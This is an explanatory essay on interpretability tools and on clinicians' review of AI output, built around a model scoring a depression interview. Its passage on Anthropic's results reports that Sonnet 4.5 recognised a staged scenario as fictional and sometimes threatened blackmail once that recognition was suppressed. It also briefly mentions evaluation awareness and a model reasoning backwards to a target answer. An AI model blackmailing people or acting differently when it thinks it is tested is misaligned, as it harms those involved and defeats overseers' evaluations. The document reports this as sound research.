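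One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the word "spider" appeared in the readout of the middle layers although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how far h pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts, after which the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 70% of the time for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

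Much of what a probe finds can have little to do with the model's answer. In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unstated concept in 90 questions by averaging activations, then divided its direction into two parts. The part that a few J-lens directions could express accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping this part alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-lens part.

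The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the part of the activations that a few J-lens directions can express. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations. The paper compares the J-space with the "global workspace", which in one neuroscience theory holds the information that the brain can use for speech and deliberate thought. For a psychologist, this debatable comparison matters less than the experiments on what the model can do without the J-space.

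### Would a depression score pass through the J-space?

In one of these experiments, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it.

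The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token and tested the model on fourteen tasks. It still judged whether a text was positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions and picked facts out of passages about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero, and its summaries became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its steps.

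Scoring a clinical interview was not among the fourteen tasks, and it may or may not need the J-space. If the model bases the score on the patient's general tone, the task resembles the positive-or-negative judgement, and the J-lens might show "hopeless" and "insomnia" even though the score was computed outside the J-space. If the model first infers separate symptoms and then combines them, the J-space may be essential. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks need it. A researcher with access to the model could test this by removing the directions for "hopeless" and "insomnia" and checking whether the score stays at 16.

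The written report is more likely to depend on the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 described what a person was experiencing, such as someone waiting by the phone for dreaded news, removing J-lens directions left the text detailed but made it read something like a log of events. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a clinically relevant example in which a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to realise the danger. "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the readout while the model was still processing the user's message.

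Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed an executive in a staged scenario that gave it the chance. Early in the scenario, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the directions for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Nanda thinks this result is less reliable than the swaps, because suppressing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, which can change the rest of its reply. Still, a model might treat an obviously invented patient differently from a real one, so a good result on invented transcripts would not establish how it scores real ones.

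### How reliable are the readouts?

Anthropic tested the J-lens on its own models. Nanda and two colleagues provided a useful check by trying to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public parameters. They reproduced several results, including those on concepts shared across languages, and Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. They did not replicate the results on rhyming poetry and arithmetic, which he says could be because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

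In Qwen, on questions with an unstated middle step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs with closely related directions, such as France and Paris. Swapping France for China might then work partly because it also moves the model from Paris towards Beijing. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. This explanation therefore seems unlikely for Claude but remains possible for Qwen.

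Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens to suggest explanations, not to confirm them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) supports his caution. It tested how well the lens could predict, before a model began its reply, whether the reply would contain a particular marker. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the marker gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.531 with Anthropic's way of reading the lens and 0.717 with a longer list of relevant words. Someone searching for signs of depression would also have to choose which words to look for, and could miss "pointless" and "numb" by looking only for "sad" and "hopeless".

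The standard J-lens can also identify only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. If a model splits "unhappiness" into pieces, the lens has no direction for the whole word, though Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend the method to longer expressions. The readout also lists words without showing how they relate, so "hopeless", "brother" and "patient" could all appear in it without indicating who has lost hope.

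The results also depend on when the researcher reads the lens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens mathematically and concluded that it mainly reflects a few concepts the model is about to express. Gurnee and colleagues found that the readout switches to the next token in a model's final layers. Just before the model writes the score, the lens may therefore show little more than "16" and "15" in those layers, which the psychologist could already have learned from the output probabilities.

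### Models trained to describe activations

A language model can also learn to describe activations in full sentences. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually start with a copy of the model they want to study, which tends to work better than a different model, and train the copy in one of several ways. An activation oracle receives activations and a question, such as "Is this text about a sick person?", and learns from examples with known answers. A natural-language autoencoder learns to write a description from which the activations can be rebuilt, so leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse.

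A free-text description of a model's activations could in principle specify that the hopelessness belongs to the patient's brother, which a list of single words can't express. But Gurnee and colleagues note that such descriptions carry a higher risk of claims with no basis in the activations, and they take more compute to produce than a J-lens readout.

A plausible description of what a model represents is especially hard to judge because much of it can be guessed from the transcript. Anyone who reads that a patient barely sleeps could guess that the model represents insomnia. A fair test therefore compares the describing model with one that sees only the transcript. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents had to predict how a model would respond to altered inputs. Tools that read activations, including activation oracles, gave the agents no advantage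 over the transcript alone. Barez and colleagues also cite a study by Li and colleagues in which models solved standard tests of such descriptions without access to the activations, so a good score on those tests is not evidence that a description came from the activations.

### Access to closed models

All these methods require access to a model's activations, and erasure, steering and swaps also require changing them while the model runs. A commercial service normally returns only text, sometimes with the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. A psychologist who gets the 16 from such a service usually can't use any of these methods, and neither can an independent researcher she hires. Gurnee and colleagues could examine Claude because they had access through Anthropic, which makes it. Nanda hopes to use the J-lens on Gemini, his employer's model, but he tested it on Qwen.

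Tools for finding concepts inside models with public parameters are becoming easy to obtain. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens and helped set up an online demonstration, and Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Barez and colleagues list ready-made sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3.1. Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens averaged over ten texts worked almost as well as one averaged over a thousand, and Nanda and colleagues used 25 texts for most of their replication. The same team built a J-lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters using only four texts, which took about an hour on eight data-centre processors, but they did not check it thoroughly.

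However, researchers can't use an open model to explain a closed model's output. Barez and colleagues find reasonable evidence that separately trained models develop some similar features and ways of computing, but weaker evidence that their internal representations match. Even if Qwen also estimated 16 from the transcript, and a researcher traced its estimate to hopelessness, the commercial model could have reached that number from the patient's tone or the pause marks. A psychologist who wants to apply these methods to her own assessment would have to use the open model for scoring, after checking that it scores interviews well enough.

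## Can the steps behind a single answer be traced?

Suppose the clinic scores its interviews with an open model, and a researcher finds that the model represents poor sleep and hopelessness while it processes the transcript. She still doesn't know whether either representation led to the score of 16, or through which steps. To find out, she needs to trace the circuit, the parts of the model that connect those representations to the score. She can look for it by copying activations from one run of the model into another, or by mapping the influences within a single run.

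### Copying a state from one run to another

Activation patching starts with two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. In the earlier example, the transcript with "I barely sleep" scored 16 and the version with "I sleep well" scored 11. The researcher runs the model on the first version and saves its activations. She then runs it on the second version, but at one place she overwrites the activations with the saved ones and lets the model continue. If the score rises from 11 towards 16, that place held information that makes the difference. The share of the gap that the copy restores is

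(patched score − 11) / (16 − 11)

The invented results below are for a model with 32 layers. The scores are averages weighted by the model's probability for each number, so they can change by less than a point.

| Activations copied | Score | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep phrase, layer 5 | 15.5 | 90% |
| Sleep phrase, layer 25 | 11.5 | 10% |
| Last token before the score, layer 5 | 11.0 | 0% |
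| Last token before the score, layer 25 | 15.0 | 80% |

In the early layers, the information that matters is still at the sleep phrase. By layer 25, attention has moved most of it to the position where the model is about to write the number. The researcher can then copy smaller parts, such as single neurons or attention heads (the attention mechanisms that run in parallel in each layer), to trace the route more precisely.

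Patching shows where the difference lies but not what it means, because the copied activations contain everything that distinguishes the two phrases, including the fact that one sounds more negative. The direction of copying also matters. If the researcher copies the "I sleep well" activations into the run that scored 16, the score may hardly fall because another part of the model makes up for the change. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, suspected such compensation when they tried to stop a model from repeating a name. They had to interfere with roughly 3% to 10% of its attention heads, but with fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads so that these could not compensate.

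### Building an attribution graph

To use patching, a researcher must already have an idea of what to vary, whereas an attribution graph needs only one prompt. The graph is a diagram of the features that were active while the model produced one token, with links that show how strongly each influenced the others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* how they built such graphs at Anthropic.

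They first train a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward steps, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder imitates a calculation. For layer ℓ, it computes

aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓ xℓ)

ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ

Here xℓ is the list of numbers entering the calculation, aℓ holds the strengths of the features, and ŷℓ is the imitation of the feed-forward step's output. Training sets the numbers in E and D. JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into zero, so only a few features are active. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and to all later ones, which shortens the chains a person has to follow. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active for each token.

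The substitute model imitates the original imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" that contain whatever the features missed. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original model's run. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections force this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

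The strength of a link is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. Suppose a hopelessness feature receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a feature for "I don't see the point", 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 from a feature for talk about the workplace, and 0.7 from an error node. Its total input is 3.2, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. The contributions can be added this way only because the researchers hold the attention weights and a rescaling step fixed.

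Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software removes those that matter least. It first rescales the links into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, and stores them in a table A. It then adds up the routes of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

If a sleep feature supplies 0.5 of the input to an insomnia feature, which supplies 0.4 of the input to the answer, the sleep feature's influence through this route is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The software keeps the nodes with the most total influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues could usually cut the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of what the graph explained. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 27 made it much easier to understand but lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58 out of 1.

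Finally, a person labels the remaining features and groups those that seem to play the same role.

### Checking the graph against the original model

The finished graph describes the substitute model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin, and the graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. The Texas step therefore mattered, but the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut and a chain of steps at the same time.

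Interventions can also expose gaps in an explanation. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one route that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the total. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

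Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later. A graph can therefore show an important step correctly but be wrong about what happens several steps later.

### A diagnosis between the question and the answer

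One case that Lindsey and colleagues studied comes close to clinical reasoning. They described to the model a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

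The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, but features for the condition were active before the model answered. According to the graph, the pregnancy features contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure features and then those for the other symptoms. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for further symptoms of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which a doctor might consider as alternative diagnoses, were also active.

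The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. Features for the related symptoms became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. This is good evidence that the model had formed a candidate diagnosis and used it to choose the question. The model also cited pre-eclampsia when it went on to explain the answer, so in this case its explanation agreed with the trace.

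Lindsey and colleagues call the case a proof of concept, with textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis. In a less clear case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model's answer was to ask about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from his swollen ankles and breathlessness, as a doctor would expect. But features for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart also contributed to the answer, and these received only weak input from any symptom he had listed. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. The graph did not establish that the model had a good reason for asking about chest pain, although the question was sensible.

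A depression score is probably closer to this second case. Pre-eclampsia is a single concept that links the symptoms to the next question, whereas a severity score may combine many weak signs, any of which can shift it by one or two points.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes and say that even in those cases they explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues report that in a smaller, 18-layer model, the substitute without corrections predicted the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. This figure isn't comparable to the first, because a substitute can predict the same token and still produce a graph that nobody understands.

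Some graphs fail because too many of their nodes are error nodes. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to the words that caused it. Interview transcripts are more ordinary than this scrambled text, but false starts and unusual transcription marks might also make a model's answer harder to trace than its answer to a tidy case description.

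The graphs also show only active features by default, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active unless features for a familiar name or topic suppress them. When researchers asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named one that he had not written. His familiar name seems to have partly suppressed the features that would have led it to decline to answer. Similarly, the familiar format of an interview might suppress a model's warning that information is missing, so that the model scores the interview even though it never covered appetite or concentration. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare the graph with one for an interview where the model does give the warning.

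Holding attention weights fixed creates another gap in the original method. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered B by copying the letter from option B, but not why it attended to that option. The method could fail in the same way if a psychologist asked a model to choose among lettered severity bands.

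Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover this step. Before softmax, an attention score depends on pairs of features, one at the token that is looking back and one at the earlier token. The contribution of features i and j is

aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

where the a's are the features' activations, the v's are their directions, and W contains the attention head's own parameters. In the history question, a feature for correct answers at 1945 drew attention to option B. When the researchers suppressed this feature there and added it to one of the wrong dates, the model's answer changed. This kind of analysis might eventually show whether a model has attributed a brother's hopelessness to the patient. But all the earlier tokens compete for attention, and researchers still have to look by hand for the features that steered the model away from the others.

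Long answers are also hard to trace because each graph explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to test that picture. Tracing every token in a 1,000-token report would therefore take at least 1,000 hours, or 25 40-hour weeks. If the model writes out its reasoning before the score, the trace of "16" may also lead only to an earlier line such as "sleep problems: 3", which must then be traced too.

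Other researchers trace an answer through the text without examining the model's internals. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses "attribution graph" to mean a set of links between pieces of text, which connect the prompt to the answer through the sentences the model wrote in between. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reports that older attribution tools are very slow on long reasoning and tend to attribute the answer to the model's own intermediate text instead of the original input. It proposes a faster method. These approaches could help connect a conclusion in a report with a passage in the interview, but they don't identify the computation that links the two.

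### More than one circuit can fit

More than one circuit in a model can produce the same answer, so a researcher who finds one may wrongly conclude that she has found the only one. Suppose she switches off everything except a route through the hopelessness features, and the model still answers 16. A colleague keeps only a route through the transcriber's pause marks and also gets 16. The score falls to 7 only when both routes are off. A patient would have good reason to object to a score that came from the pause marks, but not to one that came from the hopelessness features.

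The evidence may fit several circuits equally well, which is known as the identifiability problem. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 with networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could support more than one account of what its parts were doing.

An attribution graph can depend on the substitute used to build it. Ameisen and colleagues traced the same prompt, an analogy about capital cities, with two kinds of substitute. One graph contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen. In the other, the cross-layer transcoder had collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes how the original model works if that model contains the longer chain.

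Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. Readable substitutes depend on categories that researchers supply, and readers can mistake these for the model's own concepts. Someone has to decide, for example, that twelve features belong together under the label "hopelessness". Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. This makes the tests fairer, but another researcher might still have grouped the features differently.

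One response to the identifiability problem is to test the candidates more rigorously. In the example, the researcher could switch off each route in the intact model, then both together, and discover that each was a backup for the other. She could also check whether a circuit predicts the results of new interventions and works for other transcripts. Such tests rule out many candidates, though perhaps not all.

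Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable when two explanations predict the same score for every transcript, because choosing between them wouldn't change any patient's result. The reply doesn't help when two explanations agree about one transcript but differ about others. The hopelessness circuit and the pause-mark circuit both explain this patient's 16, but they predict different scores for a cheerful patient whose transcriber marks every pause.

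### Tracing by AI agents

AI agents could reduce the human work that tracing requires. Ordinary software can already switch off connections one at a time and record the effects, but someone has to name the features, group them and decide what to test next. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method of grouping features met all their needs. By November 2026, the agents in Goodfire's study of Qwen could describe single neurons well enough to predict when those neurons would activate on random text, but a description of how hundreds of features work together is harder to check.

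As with models that describe activations, a fair test would compare the agent with one that has only the transcript. Here, both agents would predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for this kind of automated work and discuss how to combine it with human analysis.

Anthropic has released *circuit-tracer*, a public library for tracing circuits, which two participants in its fellowship programme developed. The software draws a graph and lets users test the graph by changing features, but it works only with models that already have trained transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers at several organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. A clinic with an open model could therefore try the method, but it would need a specialist to interpret the results.

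### Models built to be readable

Developers can try to make a language model easier to trace by training it to have fewer connections. In November 2025, OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, language models trained so that most of their parameters are exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher has far fewer routes to consider.

In one task, the model had to close quoted text in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers removed every part of the model that the task did not need and found a small circuit they could follow from start to finish. One neuron detected that a quotation mark was present, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head then used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. For a set of simple tasks like this, the circuits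 were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

OpenAI estimated that sparse models, whose circuits are easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more parameters to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and even a small current model has billions. Matching quotation marks is also a much more precise task than judging depression, so a sparse model that could score interviews might still need a large circuit to do it.

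OpenAI also reported early attempts to link sparse models to ordinary ones, so that the sparse models could be used to explain the ordinary ones. This would keep the ordinary model's ability, but it would again raise the question of whether a readable substitute works the same way as the model it explains.

### Contesting the score of 16

The patient might object to her score because she sleeps badly only when her newborn wakes her. If the clinic used an open model and obtained a usable trace, it could check whether features for the baby reduced the influence of poor sleep on the score. The trace might also reveal a reason that the model's explanation left out. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had worked backwards from a target answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it. A model would be doing something similar if it took its score from the referring doctor's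 opinion and then rated the symptoms to match.

Finding no such problem in a trace is much weaker evidence, as was a model's failure to report a planted concept. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters in a safety audit.

A trace, like an attribution, can't establish whether 16 is the right score. It also doesn't give the patient a rule she can apply, as a simple points formula would. Pafla and colleagues imagine a clinic that uses such a formula to decide which patients with chest pain need a rapid heart review. The staff can see that a raised blood marker would change the decision for one patient. When the staff ask a chatbot what would change its recommendation, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

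An attribution graph describes one run on one input, so it would not turn the chatbot into that kind of rule. If the patient asks what her score would have been without the remark about sleep, or if a trace suggests that the pause marks raised her score, the clinic still has to change the transcript and run the model again. The patient can compare the two results without understanding the graph.

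## Does review by a psychologist catch a model's errors?

Most psychologists will read what the model wrote, correct anything that looks wrong and sign the report. Few will trace the model's circuits before they accept a score, and many won't rerun the transcript either. Professional guidance relies heavily on the psychologist's review. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *Using AI in psychological practice*, psychologists must review and edit what AI tools write and are solely responsible for the outcome.

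Farmer (2025), in *AI in psychoeducational assessment*, surveyed 100 school psychologists who used AI at work, 45 of whom used it to write reports. Nearly all users (94%) edited the text before using it. But a psychologist can polish a sentence without checking it against the interview, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

### Why a reviewer may accept a wrong score

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a psychologist to accept a score of 16 that should have been 9, or to miss a remark about hoarded pills because the model's summary left it out.

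One reason psychologists miss a model's errors is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Suppose a psychologist would have estimated 9 on her own. If she sees the model's estimate of 16 first, she may lower it only to 13.

Checking also takes effort, since she would have to reread a long interview to verify the 16. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. Gemma Sharp, who led the work on the Australian guidelines, worries that tired or rushed psychologists will simply copy and paste. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent writing adds to the problem but found no study that had tested this directly.

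The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A psychologist who has checked ten of a model's scores and found them all right may therefore miss an error in the eleventh.

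### Explanations that did not protect clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise bad advice from AI. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had relied on.

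Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the loss. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the images showed the biased models using irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This is like the psychologist seeing the transcriber's pause marks highlighted as the main reason for the 16 and accepting the score anyway.

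*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) studied a decision closer to psychological practice. The researchers asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one, and a third of the recommendations were wrong. They wrote the recommendations themselves to control the errors. Five experts rated every drug for every patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice.

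| What the clinicians saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Incorrect recommendation, all versions | 0.299 |
| Incorrect, with four influential features of the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Incorrect, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

The gain from correct recommendations could easily be due to chance, but the loss from incorrect ones was statistically significant. Among the explanations, only the list of features made incorrect advice significantly worse than no advice. The effect was small, just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Such a list is similar to the attributions a psychologist might receive with a depression score. The prescribing rules seemed to do less harm, perhaps because a clinician can compare them with what she already knows. However, the study did not establish a difference between the two kinds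 of explanation.

Overall, the clinicians scored 0.356 with recommendations and 0.357 without. They would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation, including the wrong ones, so they also ignored a lot of good advice. Their confidence hardly changed, which means a reviewer can't count on feeling unsure when the advice is bad.

Knowing about machine learning didn't solve the problem. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with it followed 5% of the recommendations, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. But the more familiar clinicians were slightly less accurate and more confident. A sceptical attitude may not help either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians, whatever they thought of AI, gave more treatment to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug.

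### Trials with language models

Jabbour and Jacobs tested short predictions, whereas a language model can discuss a case at length. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, shows that wrong advice is still harmful in this form. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

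Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning across six patients, compared with 73.3% for those offered recommendations with errors for three of the six. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three patients whose recommendations had no errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The flawed recommendations lowered scores even though consulting ChatGPT was optional. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted it.

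Other trials found the opposite problem, in which physicians made too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

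In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) responded by designing a system that compared its analysis with the clinician's, listed agreements and disagreements, and commented on both. In a test with 70 physicians, accuracy was 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the physicians gave their own answer before consulting the AI, and 85% when they consulted it from the start. So a language model can improve clinical judgement considerably, at least on written cases where its own answers are mostly right.

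Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. Software was barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a serious error.

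### Explanations that did help

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, got a much better result with explanations. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from images and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step explanation. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a single diagnosis.

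Part of this gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the explanations had no significant effect.

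When the model's diagnosis and its reasons were both wrong, the radiologists accepted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases if the model explained it step by step and in 30.6% if it gave a single diagnosis. The model erred on different cases in each format, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that written reasoning helped the radiologists catch errors. When the model listed five diagnoses, they adopted the top one in 80% of such cases. Listing alternatives seems to have made the first diagnosis more persuasive, even though a list looks cautious.

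*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found a benefit, but tested only correct advice. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images raised it only to 88.5%, and this further change was not statistically significant.

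These results differ mainly because the advice was right more often in some studies than in others. The expertise of the person receiving the advice matters too. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, who had less to gain. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such studies, reports that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

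Review probably also works better when the psychologist can check the model's explanation against something other than the model. If the model writes "she wakes at four most mornings", the psychologist can look for this in the transcript, but she can't do the same with "the overall presentation suggests moderately severe depression". The first sentence is useful even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached a score of 16, because it leads the psychologist to evidence about the patient. But checking it won't reveal anything the model left out.

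### Interpretations that fit almost anyone

A written interpretation can be true of a patient without distinguishing her from other people. "She can be self-critical and sometimes doubts her decisions" describes most people. People tend to accept such statements as accurate personal descriptions, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In 1948 Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a supposedly individual profile. Every student received the same text, which Forer had taken mostly from an astrology book. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5.

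The effect became a practical concern in the 1960s, when the Mayo Clinic and others began using computers to write interpretations of personality tests. In 1972 Jerry O'Dell compared genuine computer-written interpretations with vague ones that would suit nearly everybody. People rated the vague ones as more accurate, so a client's or clinician's feeling that a report sounded right was poor evidence that the program was accurate.

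A reviewing psychologist judges a description of someone else, but she can make a similar mistake. If she reads "self-critical" and looks for support in the interview, she will find some, as she would for almost any patient. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are depressed, and the word fits 90% of those who are and 85% of those who aren't. Learning that it fits a patient raises the probability of depression only from 50% to about 51%. Suppose "wakes at four and can't get back to sleep" fits far fewer patients, 40% of those who are depressed and 10% of the others. Learning that it fits a patient raises the probability to 80%.

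None of the trials described above measured the Barnum effect in text from language models. Sharp warns that tools which suggest next steps for a client can "give false authority to generic suggestions". In *Human vs. Machine*, 249 licensed American psychologists rated reports that ChatGPT-4 or a person had written from invented data. They rated the human reports higher for overall quality but preferred ChatGPT's recommendations. Advice to sleep regularly and see friends is hard to fault in any report, so those ratings don't show whether the recommendations suited the particular patient.

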